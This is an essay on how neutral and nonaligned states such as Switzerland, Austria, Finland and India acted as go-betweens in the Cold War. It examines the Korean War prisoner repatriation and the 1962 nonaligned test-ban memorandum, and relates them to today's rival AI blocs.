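# Neutral and nonaligned states as go-betweens, from the Cold War to the AI blocs

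## What neutral, nonaligned and hedging states are, and what go-betweens do

A go-between is a third party that helps two rivals deal with each other. During the Cold War, the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to 1991, states outside both alliances often played this role. They hosted talks, carried messages, drafted compromises, and helped check whether governments kept to their arms agreements. This record now matters for artificial intelligence because the United States leads one grouping of states on AI, Pax Silica, and China leads another, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Governments that deal with both may one day have to choose between them. Any loss from that choice would depend on what the Cold War go-betweens did, and on whether they could do it because they were outside the alliances.

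### The two blocs

A bloc is a group of states gathered around one great power, with commitments that limit its members' dealings with the rival. The western bloc was centred on NATO, the military alliance founded in 1949. It also had CoCom, a committee through which members controlled what they sold to the communist countries. In the east, Moscow signed security treaties with its neighbours one by one and posted advisers in its embassies to keep their governments in line (Kansikas, 2017, *Dismantling the Soviet Security System*). It added an economic organisation in 1949 and the Warsaw Pact, its answer to NATO, in 1955.

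At first, both blocs disliked countries staying out. Johanna Rainio-Niemi, in a chapter of Crump and Erlandsson's *Margins for Manoeuvre in Cold War Europe* (2020), traces how that changed. In 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, dismissed the idea of neutralising countries by agreement because he thought only the West would honour the agreement. By about 1953 Washington had come to accept the Swedish and Swiss versions of neutrality, and from the mid-1950s the Soviet leadership courted neutral governments all over the world. Decolonisation added to the number of such states, and by 1960 a majority of UN General Assembly members had declared a wish to stay outside the blocs.

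### Neutral states: Switzerland, Austria and Finland

A neutral state stays out of military alliances and wars as a settled policy. The legal core of neutrality is the Hague Conventions of 1907, which apply in wartime. Belligerents must respect the neutral's territory, and the neutral must give neither side military help, keep their forces off its soil, and apply any export restrictions equally to both. Fischer, Aunesluoma and Makko (2016), in *Neutrality and Nonalignment in World Politics during the Cold War*, distinguish neutrality in one particular war from permanent neutrality, which is a promise to stay neutral in all future wars. Permanent neutrality also limits what a state can do in peacetime, because nobody would believe its promise if it had joined an alliance or let in foreign bases. What else it requires in peacetime depends on custom and each government's judgement, and the European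 neutrals differed from one another.

Switzerland is the oldest case. It committed itself to permanent neutrality in an agreement with the great powers at the Congress of Vienna in 1815. Since 1848 the constitution has obliged the government and parliament to safeguard neutrality, but it does not list neutrality among the country's purposes. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) calls it a means to an end in *Neutrality* (2026). The Swiss still argue about how strict their neutrality should be. After Russia attacked Ukraine, Switzerland largely adopted the European Union's sanctions, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, and continued to call itself neutral. On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters rejected a popular initiative that would have forbidden sanctions against warring states unless the UN had adopted them first.

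Austria adopted neutrality to end its occupation by American, Soviet, British and French forces, which had been in the country since 1945. In April 1955 an Austrian delegation in Moscow promised neutrality on the Swiss model, and a month later the four powers signed the treaty that restored Austrian independence. On 26 October, the first day without foreign troops, parliament passed Austria's constitutional law on neutrality (1955). In two short articles, Austria declares its permanent neutrality "of her own free will", undertakes to defend it by every means it has, and renounces military alliances and foreign bases for good.

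The phrase about free will had legal consequences. Helmut Tichy, a legal adviser to the Austrian foreign ministry, explains in *Austria's Permanent Neutrality* that neutrality was a political condition of the 1955 treaty, not a legal requirement, so Austria may interpret the status itself and even end it. Austria used this freedom at once by joining the United Nations in December 1955, which Switzerland did only in 2002.

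Finland is hard to classify as neutral because it had a security treaty with the Soviet Union. Stalin proposed the treaty in February 1948, modeled on the one he had just made with Hungary. The Finns refused a military alliance, and the two governments signed a compromise that April. Finland agreed to repel any attack by Germany or its allies on Finland, or on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Soviet troops would help only if both governments agreed they were needed, a condition that the Library of Congress's Country Studies series singles out as the protection of Finnish sovereignty. Another article barred Finland from joining alliances aimed at Moscow. The preamble mentioned Finland's wish to stay neutral, which for decades was the closest Finnish neutrality came to having a basis in a treaty.

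For a time Finland even failed the usual test on foreign bases, since the Soviet Union kept its naval base at Porkkala until after 1955. Moscow also stretched the treaty well beyond defence. In August 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, invoked it when he asked President Urho Kekkonen to put off a free trade agreement with the European Community, and Finland waited until the following summer to sign. Kansikas cites a Russian scholar, Maxim Korobochkin, who placed Finland somewhere between a military ally and a benevolent neutral. Rainio-Niemi puts more weight on how the Finns used the language of neutrality after 1955 to widen their room for manoeuvre with Moscow. The two readings are compatible, since Finland was less free than Sweden but much freer than Hungary. Its case is useful because it shows that a state can be outside a bloc and still within a great power's reach.

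None of these states was neutral in its opinions. All of them, and Sweden too, were democracies with market economies. According to Gärtner's *Neutrality* (2024), Washington had an informal checklist for identifying genuine neutrals, which mainly required a country to be armed, democratic and open to free markets. "Outside the blocs" therefore describes a state's treaties and bases more than its sympathies.

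### Nonaligned states: India

A nonaligned state refuses to join either superpower's bloc but claims the right to take positions on disputes. The idea came from India in the 1950s and spread among newly independent countries. Nonalignment has no basis in law and does not require a state to stay out of wars. India, for example, fought Pakistan in 1965 and remained nonaligned.

The nearest thing to a definition of nonalignment dates from 1961, when governments preparing the first conference of nonaligned countries had to decide whom to invite. Fischer and colleagues reproduce the criteria. A candidate should have an independent foreign policy, or at least be moving towards one, and should consistently support movements for national independence. It must not belong to a multilateral alliance formed because of the great powers' conflict. A bilateral pact with a great power could be acceptable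 if the parties had not made it with that conflict in mind, an exception that left a good deal of room for interpretation. The Non-Aligned Movement dates from that September, when twenty-five states met in Belgrade.

Speaking up against colonialism was a condition of membership for nonaligned states, so India could not stay silent on colonial rule as neutral Switzerland could. American officials disliked this. In 1956 Vice President Richard Nixon contrasted neutrals that shared American principles with "neutralists" that drew no moral line between the communist world and the free one. Rainio-Niemi argues that this distinction favoured the European neutrals, who did more of the mediating and hosting as a result. Henry Kissinger, then an academic, asked in 1962 why governments that had trouble organising their own countries should be wiser than others about everyone else's problems. His doubt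 about their competence was fair to raise, but India had by then handled a very difficult job in Korea.

### Hedgers

A hedging state keeps working ties with two rivals so that it doesn't depend on either. Hedging is a matter of conduct, not legal status, so neutral, nonaligned and even allied states can do it. Gärtner treats hedging as a kind of neutrality and links it to a wish for more independence from large powers. The clearest example in AI is Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO.

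A small state that joins an alliance may be drawn into its patron's war, which scholars call entrapment, while one that stays out may have to face a threat alone, which they call abandonment. States that hedge try to reduce both risks by staying valuable to both sides.

### The four functions

Go-betweens do four kinds of work:

- They host talks. Vienna gave John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev a place to meet in June 1961.
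- They carry messages. Switzerland has passed notes between Washington and Tehran since 1980 as a protecting power, meaning a state that represents another's interests in a country with which it has broken relations.
- They draft compromises. In April 1962 eight nonaligned states put a joint memorandum on a nuclear test ban before the disarmament conference in Geneva.
- They supervise or test compliance. Swedish and Swiss officers served on the commission that watched over the Korean armistice of 1953.

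A tester is a go-between with the technical skill and access to check what one side says about its weapons or AI systems. Testers are rarer than hosts because they need that skill and access.

Diplomats have two older terms for some of what go-betweens do, good offices and mediation, and they use them loosely. When a United Nations committee discussed good offices in 2024, delegations agreed that the aim is to get the parties negotiating directly again. Some distinguished good offices from mediation, in which the third party gets involved in the substance of the dispute, while others made the distinction less firmly. The UN's description of good offices, quoted in UNITAR's *A Manual for UN Mediators*, ranges from delivering a message to direct mediation. United Nations University cites writers who count a well-timed telephone call from the secretary-general as good offices.

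The narrow sense of "good offices" is better, because the wide one doesn't help in working out what a particular go-between contributed. In the narrow sense, good offices help two parties talk without making proposals on the substance, while mediation includes such proposals. Hosting and carrying messages are then good offices, and drafting is mediation. Supervision is neither, since it usually begins once the parties have agreed on something. Even the narrow sense has awkward cases. In *Switzerland's policy of neutrality*, the Swiss government gives the summit on peace in Ukraine that it hosted as an example of its good offices, although Russia did not attend.

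The distinction matters because standing outside the blocs could be essential to one function and irrelevant to another. A host must be able to offer a quiet city and visas for everyone. A mediator needs both sides to take its drafts seriously, and a tester needs instruments and people who can read them.

Outsiders seldom act as go-betweens out of pure goodwill. Gärtner, an advocate of neutrality, argues that great powers respect a neutral only if it is credible and useful, and that it can be useful either as a buffer between armies or by providing services. Bruno Kreisky, Austria's chancellor in the 1970s, worked hard to bring international organisations to Vienna, which Gärtner sees as a practical way of deterring a nuclear attack on the city. Rainio-Niemi notes that analysts of the period also wrote of third parties that stirred up conflicts between the blocs for their own gain.

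### Absorption

Absorption is a hedger's move into a bloc. It can happen by treaty, by exclusive membership or by dependence.

A state gives up nonalignment most visibly when it joins an alliance by treaty. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022 and are now members, obliged to help defend the others.

Exclusive membership means joining an organisation whose rules restrict what a state may do with the other side. Sweden and Switzerland saw the danger early. Both took part in the economic programmes that the United States launched in Europe after the war, but made it clear that they wanted to avoid CoCom and its controls on eastern trade. Joining a western body did not put them in the western bloc, though joining one that governed their dealings with the East might have.

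A state can become dependent on one side without signing anything. It comes to rely on that side for fuel or credit (or, in AI, for chips and models) until it cannot risk offending its supplier. Fischer and colleagues report that most of the Cold War neutrals feared this enough to design their trade policy so that no supplier could force them out of neutrality in a war. Of the three routes, this is the hardest to put a date on, and a government may be well along it before anyone notices.

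Absorption can also be partial. Austria joined the European Union in 1995 and amended its constitution so it could take full part in the Union's foreign policy. Tichy describes what remains of its neutrality as a core: Austria joins no wars or alliances, hosts no foreign bases, and has a duty to defend its neutrality.

### The claim and how to test it

The case for worrying about absorption rests on four premises:

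1. Rival great powers need certain services, such as a place to talk or a check on compliance, that they cannot provide for each other.
2. Only states outside both blocs can supply them.
3. Blocs, as they harden, remove the outsiders.
4. Nothing replaces what the outsiders did.

If all four premises hold, tighter blocs leave the rivals with fewer ways to settle anything. If one fails, they may lose little or nothing. The premise that only outsiders can do the work looks the weakest. The International Institute for Peace's *Friends with Enemies* (2020), the conclusions of a Vienna conference held to celebrate 65 years of Austrian neutrality, credits the European neutrals with particular success in mediation and arms control. But it acknowledges that Germany and Norway, both NATO members, have taken on many of the same roles. Research on mediation has also found that openly biased mediators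 sometimes succeed.

General arguments will not settle this, so the same three questions apply to each case, from the Korean prisoners of war to the AI diplomacy of 2026. What did the go-between do? Did its standing outside the blocs matter? Who else could have done it? The best evidence on the second question is a case where one of the rivals turned down an aligned candidate and accepted an outsider for the same job. Answering the third takes some guesswork about events that never happened, but there was often a real alternative: another government, the UN secretariat, a group of private scientists, or a direct line between the two capitals.

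## India and the prisoners of the Korean War, 1950–1954

The Korean War began in June 1950, when communist North Korea invaded the South. The UN Command, an American-led force fighting under the UN flag, came to the South's aid, and China entered on the North's side that autumn. Armistice talks began in the summer of 1951, after the front had settled near the 38th parallel, the prewar dividing line between the two Koreas. According to the Lieber Institute's *Prisoner of War Repatriation and Interpretive Choice*, the negotiators narrowed their disagreements over the following months to three: the rebuilding of military airfields, the membership of a commission to supervise the armistice, and the return of prisoners of war.

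The dispute over prisoners delayed an armistice longer than any other issue. China and North Korea wanted all their captured soldiers back, as the Geneva Convention of 1949 seemed to require. The UN Command refused to send anyone home by force, and many of its prisoners were resisting return. It also held far more prisoners, about 132,000 in April 1953, while China and North Korea held about 12,000. The UN Command's delegates walked out in October 1952, and the full talks did not resume for six months.

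### The warning of October 1950

India had by then been carrying messages for two years. It had an ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, and the United States had none. On the night of 3 October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, gave Panikkar a warning to send to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that China would not stand by if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. The warning came late. According to the Chinese text of the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while Delhi would need eighteen to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

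The State Department forwarded the message to the Army the same day, as Thompson recounts in *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)*. On 5 October James Webb, the acting secretary of state, relayed it to embassies from Paris to Rangoon and asked for any information that might clarify Chinese or Soviet intentions. His telegram, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950), included the condition that China would not act if only South Korean troops crossed, which is at most implicit in the published Chinese text.

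American troops crossed anyway. Between 14 October and 1 November some 80,000 Chinese soldiers entered Korea without Washington noticing, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter from a US Army history. The warning failed partly because Western governments distrusted Panikkar, as the Indian History Collective's *Panikkar’s 1950 Ordeal* describes. But a more trusted ambassador might not have changed much, since China's foreign ministry also issued a blunt public warning a few days before its troops moved, and the advance continued.

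Zhou continued to use India as a go-between. On 13 December, Zhou (1950) told China's delegates in New York what they could tell Benegal Rau, India's representative at the UN, about China's terms for a ceasefire.

### Krishna Menon's resolution

In the autumn of 1952 India went from carrying messages to drafting a proposal of its own. The Truman administration wanted the UN General Assembly to endorse the UN Command's position on prisoners and call on the communists to accept it, as Greg Donaghy explains in *Blessed Are the Peacemakers*. V. K. Krishna Menon, an Indian delegate, instead tried to write terms that both sides could accept.

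Menon's early drafts did not satisfy the western governments. In a British account of the discussions, now in the Truman Library, the writer complained that none of the drafts clearly ruled out forced return. He also feared that an armistice that left the prisoners' fate open would end the UN Command's air pressure without getting its own men back. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told Menon that he could not accept a plan with no provision for prisoners who refused to go home.

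India presented its plan on 17 November, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a revised version on 3 December as *Resolution 610 (VII)* (1952). Menon had borrowed from both sides in the final text. The rule that nobody should use force to prevent or bring about a prisoner's return was the American position. The text also drew on the Geneva Convention, which the North Korean and Chinese side had invoked, and on a method of sorting prisoners that its commanders had proposed in October.

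Under the plan, both armies would hand their prisoners to a commission of Czechoslovakia, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland, with an umpire to break ties. Prisoners who wanted to go home could do so at once. Each side could then explain to its own remaining soldiers their right to return. After ninety days, a political conference would take up the cases of those who still refused, and if it had not settled them within another thirty days, the UN would take responsibility. The thirty-day limit partly met Acheson's objection, as the November version had simply left these prisoners to the conference.

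The United States was cool to the plan at first, but many of its allies liked it, and the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, spoke in favour of it at the UN. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, denounced it, and Zhou rejected it on 28 November. The plan passed by 54 votes to 5. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* lists the five opponents, all from the Soviet bloc.

In its formal reply, which the Marxists Internet Archive (1953) reproduces, the Chinese government called the resolution illegal and said that Menon himself did not hide that it supported the American principle. The second point was fair, since Menon had accepted that principle and offered China and North Korea a procedure that would make it easier to accept.

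### Choosing a custodian, spring 1953

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. On 28 March the Chinese and North Korean commanders agreed to an exchange of sick and wounded prisoners, which General Mark Clark of the UN Command had proposed in February without much hope. Two days later Zhou offered to transfer to a neutral state those prisoners who did not insist on going home. He still maintained that they were only frightened and would change their minds once someone explained things to them. Korean War Online's *The Beginning of the End*, from the same Army history, treats Zhou's offer as the key concession.

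When the full talks resumed on 26 April, the negotiators had to choose the neutral state. The UN Command suggested Switzerland. Nam Il, the chief communist delegate, turned it down because the UN Command had already picked Switzerland for the commission that would supervise the armistice. He wanted an Asian country and on 2 May named four: India, Burma, Indonesia and Pakistan. Washington preferred Switzerland or Sweden but nominated Pakistan.

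On 7 May Nam instead proposed a five-member commission made up of India and the four countries in Menon's resolution. President Eisenhower and his advisers thought the proposal closely resembled the Indian plan, according to Korean War Online's *The Communists Come to Terms*. But they did not want Polish and Czechoslovak soldiers behind the UN Command's lines, so they asked that India supply all the guards.

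Clark proposed a tougher, take-it-or-leave-it offer that would drop the five-nation commission and give the prisoners to Sweden or Switzerland. Washington overruled him on 23 May, partly because its allies were pressing it hard to keep to Menon's resolution. The United States had supported that resolution in December 1952, though it had failed to persuade Beijing.

The two sides signed the terms on prisoners on 8 June. Apart from India's seat, the main change from Menon's plan was that prisoners who still refused to go home after the conference's thirty days would become civilians instead of passing to the UN. Nam had rejected the UN as a custodian because it was fighting in the war.

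South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, nearly wrecked the agreement. He did not consider India neutral and refused to let Indian troops onto South Korean soil. In June he had most of the roughly 35,000 Koreans who were refusing repatriation released from the camps. By late July the UN Command counted 7,800 still held. The two sides moved the handover to the demilitarised zone between the armies and signed the armistice on 27 July.

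### The Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission

The terms of reference, also in the Marxists Internet Archive, made India the commission's chairman, umpire and executive agent, and the only supplier of troops. The commission was to decide by majority vote. One side chose Sweden and Switzerland and the other chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, so India would usually have the deciding vote. An Indian general, K. S. Thimayya, chaired the commission.

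The procedure had four steps:

1. Each army handed over the prisoners who had refused to go home.
2. Indian troops guarded them in camps in the demilitarised zone.
3. For ninety days, representatives of the prisoners' own side could interview them and try to persuade them to return, with observers from the other side present. Each side could send seven of these "explainers" for every thousand prisoners.
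4. A political conference had thirty days to decide what to do with the rest. After that the commission was to declare them civilians and help any who wanted to go to a neutral country.

The numbers below come mainly from the United Nations' *Reports of the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission* (1954) and Korean War Online's *Finale*.

| | Prisoners of the UN Command | Prisoners of China and North Korea |
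|---|---|---|
| Went home directly, August–September 1953 | over 75,000 | over 12,000 |
| Passed to the commission | 22,604 | 359 |
| Then chose to go home | just over 600 | 10 |
| Left with the Indian troops for India | about 86 | 2 |
| Went back to the side that had held them | nearly all the rest | 347 |

About two-thirds of the 22,604 prisoners were Chinese. According to the Korean War Educator, the UN Command counted 14,702 Chinese and 7,890 North Koreans, twelve fewer in total.

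India never had more than 2,818 riflemen to guard the southern camp's fifty-five compounds, although Time's *KOREA* put the whole force at 5,500. The prisoners arrived already organised, under leaders who used violence to stop others from asking to go home. In early October Thimayya told Clark that about 110 men had asked for repatriation and that none had dared to do so openly. Indian guards twice fired into groups of demonstrating prisoners.

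Thimayya's commission ruled against both sides. The UN Command disputed its unanimous decision to let Chinese and North Korean observers watch the handover. The commission also voted down a Czechoslovak motion to break up the prisoners' organisations. The Indians sympathised with the motion but thought they had too few soldiers to carry it out. When Clark complained that the commission assumed the prisoners wanted to go home, Thimayya replied that it assumed nothing either way. Time magazine was suspicious of Nehru but praised the discipline of his troops.

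The interviews mostly failed. They started only on 15 October, after quarrels over where to build the facilities, and many prisoners refused to attend. The Chinese and North Koreans used just ten of the ninety days. By December the commission had split, and its interim report passed with three votes while Sweden and Switzerland abstained and wrote their own.

The political conference did not meet in time. *Letter, General J. E. Hull to General Thimayya* (4 January 1954) set out the UN Command's case for letting the prisoners go where they chose. Later that month the commission returned them to the armies that had held them. The UN Command freed the Koreans and sent the Chinese to Taiwan.

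For four months, India held more than 22,000 prisoners whom both sides claimed, without the armistice breaking down. But it did not give every prisoner a free choice. The men who ran the compounds still controlled the prisoners, most of whom never sat through an interview.

### The Supervisory Commission and its paired neutrals

The armistice also set up the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or new weapons, beyond one-for-one replacements. India was not a member. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while China and North Korea nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The last two were Soviet allies, but they qualified because the armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea.

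This pairing gave each side two inspectors it trusted, but left nobody to break a tie. The commission had twenty inspection teams, ten at fixed ports of entry and ten mobile. In June 1953 Clark told Washington that the communists could easily evade the inspections, and that even a proven violation would probably not restart the war.

The teams in North Korea soon ran into difficulties, and the UN Command accused the North of bringing in men and equipment through other ports. South Koreans also wanted the inspectors to leave. In August 1955 some 1,200 railway workers and 300 veterans tried to storm the inspectors' compound at Wolmi-do, and American soldiers drove them back with tear gas. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command demanded that the teams leave the southern ports. They left on 9 June, and the teams in the North followed within days. A year later the United States announced that it no longer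 considered itself bound by the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 it deployed nuclear-armed missiles in the South.

The commission survived, but for decades it did little more than forward the reports the two sides gave it. After the Cold War, North Korea expelled the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, arguing that these countries had lost their neutrality when they changed sides.

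India's absence only partly explains the failure. The Repatriation Commission had a temporary job that both sides wanted done, whereas the ban on new weapons had no end date, and an umpire could not have made either side obey it. But an umpire could at least have produced a majority finding when the two pairs disagreed.

### Did India help to end the war?

The timing suggests that India deserves little of the credit. Beijing rejected Menon's plan in December 1952 and offered something close to it at the end of March 1953. Stalin had died earlier that March, and his successors seem to have wanted to end the war. Without that change in Moscow, Menon's resolution might have had no effect. Military exhaustion may also have mattered, but it explains the timing less well, because Chinese forces opened new offensives in June and July 1953.

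Both sides wanted to settle, but they still had to agree on who should hold the prisoners. They had already ruled out the UN, Switzerland and a force that included communist troops. The obvious alternative was to release everyone, as Clark had wanted to do with the Koreans. Rhee's release of Korean prisoners in June was a rough test of this, and the communists came back to the talks within weeks. This suggests that the communists needed a custodian less than they claimed, at least for the Koreans.

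For the Chinese prisoners, by contrast, a neutral custodian seems to have been close to necessary. American officials thought that the arrangement let China accept voluntary repatriation without admitting it, and the communists insisted on assurances that the remaining prisoners would reach the commission. The custodian did not have to be India, however. Burma, Indonesia and Pakistan were also on Nam's list, and all three were outside the two blocs in May 1953, though Pakistan, which Washington had nominated, joined an American-led alliance the following year.

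## Eight nonaligned states and the nuclear test ban, 1962–1963

Ten years after Krishna Menon's resolution on Korea, India again tried to write terms that two hostile sides could accept, this time with seven other governments and on a more technical subject. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since October 1958 but could not agree on how to check for underground tests. The eight governments offered a compromise in April 1962. All three powers agreed to negotiate from it, but the treaty they signed in Moscow the following year included none of the compromise's mechanisms.

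### Why underground tests were the obstacle

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters fallout that other countries can detect. They can detect an underground explosion mainly by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Scientists had one promising way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismograph should be a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so some seismographs register a push first and others a pull. However, background noise can hide that first movement if the signal is weak.

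Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and designed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten on ships. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) reports that the experts thought the network would probably record an underground explosion of one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT. But they expected that each year it would be unable to tell whether 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more were earthquakes or bombs.

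American underground tests that autumn made the problem look harder. Their signals were weaker than expected, so about twice as many earthquakes resembled an explosion of any given size. Soviet scientists disputed the American analysis at a second round of technical talks in late 1959. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist who took part, told Congress the next year that the uncertainty in estimates of how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union was much larger than the change the new data had made (quoted in Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966).

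The surest way to settle a doubtful case was to inspect the site. Washington and London wanted the right to do so on Soviet soil, which Moscow called spying. In July 1960 the Soviet delegate offered three inspections a year, while the West wanted twenty. In 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer. It also turned against having a single neutral official run the control organisation. In April of that year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "there are no neutral men".

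The Soviet Union ended an informal pause in testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. In late November Moscow proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with each side using its own instruments to check compliance. It also proposed pausing underground tests until the powers agreed on a way to control them as part of general disarmament. The West refused to rely on another unverified pause.

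### A committee with eight outsiders

The disarmament talks of 1960 had five members from NATO and five from the Warsaw Pact, and they ended that June when the eastern delegates walked out. In 1961 Washington and Moscow agreed on a larger body with eight more members: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962, with the American and Soviet delegates as permanent co-chairmen. France never took its seat, so seventeen delegations attended.

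Diplomats called all eight newcomers nonaligned, though the label was loose. Sweden was neutral. Brazil and Mexico belonged to the Rio Treaty, a defence pact that included the United States. The label best fitted Burma, Ethiopia, India and the United Arab Republic, which had attended the Belgrade conference of 1961.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the test ban in a subcommittee that excluded the eight newcomers, who could only comment on the talks in the full committee. In interviews published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories, Robert Martin of the US delegation recalled that many nonaligned delegates expected to have an agreement ready for signature in six to eight weeks. He said the abler ones soon saw how hard the details were and became useful.

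They also had a reason to hurry. On 10 April the United States and Britain announced that a series of American tests would go ahead later that month unless the Soviet Union accepted international verification, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. *West Rejects Offer Of Temporary Test Ban* (The Press, 1962) reported that all eight states spoke against new tests by anyone. Within days they had their own proposal.

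### The memorandum of 16 April 1962

The joint memorandum, ENDC/28, is two pages long and appears in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962). The first two of its six paragraphs appeal to the nuclear powers to keep trying and to build on what they already agree on. The next three contain the substance, and the last urges the powers to consider these ideas and any others.

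In paragraph 3, the eight thought that a control system of observation posts could rest "on a purely scientific and non-political basis". It could build on the seismic stations that countries already ran, or on an agreed selection of them, with better instruments and, "if necessary", new posts. This was close to the Soviet position, since Moscow wanted to rely on national stations, but the provision for new posts made some allowance for the Western position.

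Paragraph 4 adds an international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, "possibly" from nonaligned countries, and a staff. Paragraphs 4 and 5 together give the procedure for a suspicious tremor:

1. The posts send their data to the commission, which analyses them.
2. If the commission cannot tell what happened, it informs the country concerned and lists the points that need clearing up.
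3. The two consult about further steps, which may include "verification in loco", meaning a visit to the site.
4. The country gives "speedy and full co-operation".
5. The commission sends its assessment to all parties to the treaty, and each decides for itself what to do.

The problem was the wording on visits. Under paragraph 4, every party has an "obligation" to give the commission the facts it needs to identify a suspicious event. Under the next sentence, the parties "could invite" the commission to visit pursuant to this obligation. Paragraph 5 links a country's co-operation to the same obligation.

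A Soviet lawyer could point out that "could invite" leaves the choice to the host country. A Western lawyer could answer that a country obliged to supply the necessary facts must also admit the scientists when there is no other way to get those facts. The first reading fits the wording better, but it makes the obligation nearly useless in cases where the instruments have failed.

### Acceptance on two readings

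The Soviet government replied in three days. It called the memorandum constructive, offered to study it as a basis for negotiations, and said that nothing now remained of the western "myth" that a ban needed extensive international control. It also claimed that the spirit of the proposal required everyone to stop testing while the talks continued, though the memorandum contains no such request.

The United States and Britain accepted the eight powers' statement as "one of the bases" for negotiation, which let them keep their own draft treaty of April 1961 as another. On 23 April the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that he did not understand why Washington had not accepted the statement as a basis for discussion. Rusk recorded no answer beyond "well known positions" in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador*.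 The United States began its atmospheric tests before the end of April.

Britain accepted the memorandum but gave its own interpretation of it. According to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the British delegate, Joseph Godber, listed principles he found in it, beginning with an international network of detection posts. The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, objected that this list limited what Godber had accepted.

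The argument over visits reached its peak on 3 May, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962). Semyon Tsarapkin of the Soviet Union quoted the words "could invite" and argued that anyone who accepted the memorandum had to start from inspection by invitation. Arthur Dean of the United States held that the memorandum made inspections obligatory. Dean then listed the questions the eight had left open: the size of the commission, whether its scientists would represent their governments, how they would vote, and who would pay. He quoted the Ethiopian delegate's own description of the text as "not a blueprint for a treaty".

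Dean's answers to some of these questions would have changed the proposal considerably. He wanted the commissioners to be both scientists and representatives of their governments. He also wanted the commission to include the nuclear powers and to give no member a veto over an inspection. These changes would have turned a small panel of outside experts into a simpler version of the control commission that the powers had been arguing about since 1958, and Dean admitted some resemblance.

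The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, sent in mid-May, shows Washington's private view of the memorandum. The delegates reported that for four weeks all their statements on the test ban had dealt mainly with the memorandum. They had "carefully hedged" these discussions as tentative exploration, to avoid giving up any part of the American position or appearing to accept anything that conflicted with it. By making the dispute about interpretation, they had also deterred the eight states from explaining what their own document meant.

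The delegates worried most that Moscow might produce a draft treaty based on the memorandum, which would put them "in difficult position". They suggested that any new American move should be "at least superficially" related to the eight nations' proposals.

Dean compared the two readings at length on 29 May, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962). The table follows his account, so its middle column gives the Soviet case as an opponent described it.

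| | Soviet reading | Western reading |
|---|---|---|
| Observation posts | Each country runs its own and chooses which data to send | One agreed system with common standards, and new posts to fill gaps |
| Commission | Analyses what it receives and asks governments about doubtful events | Helps to run the system and decides when a visit is necessary |
| Visits | The host may invite the commission if it wishes | The host must invite the commission if the commission thinks a visit essential |

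Each side accused the other of passing off its old position as the eight nations' plan. Both were partly right, but the western delegations had moved more by then. Dean conceded that national stations would play a real part and that the commission would have to consult the host before any inspection. He also accepted that the commission would call for inspections, a right that earlier western drafts had given to the rival nuclear side. On 8 June he nevertheless told the full committee that the powers were no closer to a treaty than when the committee opened (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Fifty-Second Meeting*, 1962). He attributed this to national security concerns on both sides, and allowed that the Soviet fear of espionage "may be very real".

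### The narrowing gap, August to November 1962

The West changed its position again in August, after an American research programme called Project Vela produced new data on detection. It had wanted nineteen posts in the Soviet Union, operated by 380 foreigners, but now accepted that Soviet citizens could run them. On 20 August, Sir Michael Wright of the British delegation attributed the change to the data. The memorandum probably made the change easier, since it offered the West a compromise that Moscow had not proposed.

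The best evidence that the memorandum brought the sides closer is Wright's speech in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Seventy-Second Meeting* (1962). Wright called the memorandum the "bridge" across a narrow gap. The West had earlier wanted twenty inspections a year, with about six inspectors each, and then between twelve and twenty inspections. It would now discuss fewer, while the Soviet figure was zero. Wright offered to let the inspectors travel in Soviet aircraft with Soviet pilots and as many Soviet observers as Moscow liked.

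He had also been encouraged by a speech in which the Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, accepted the memorandum's procedure of examination, notification and consultation "without any reservation". Kuznetsov added that inspection by invitation was not obligatory but did not rule out inspection in specific cases.

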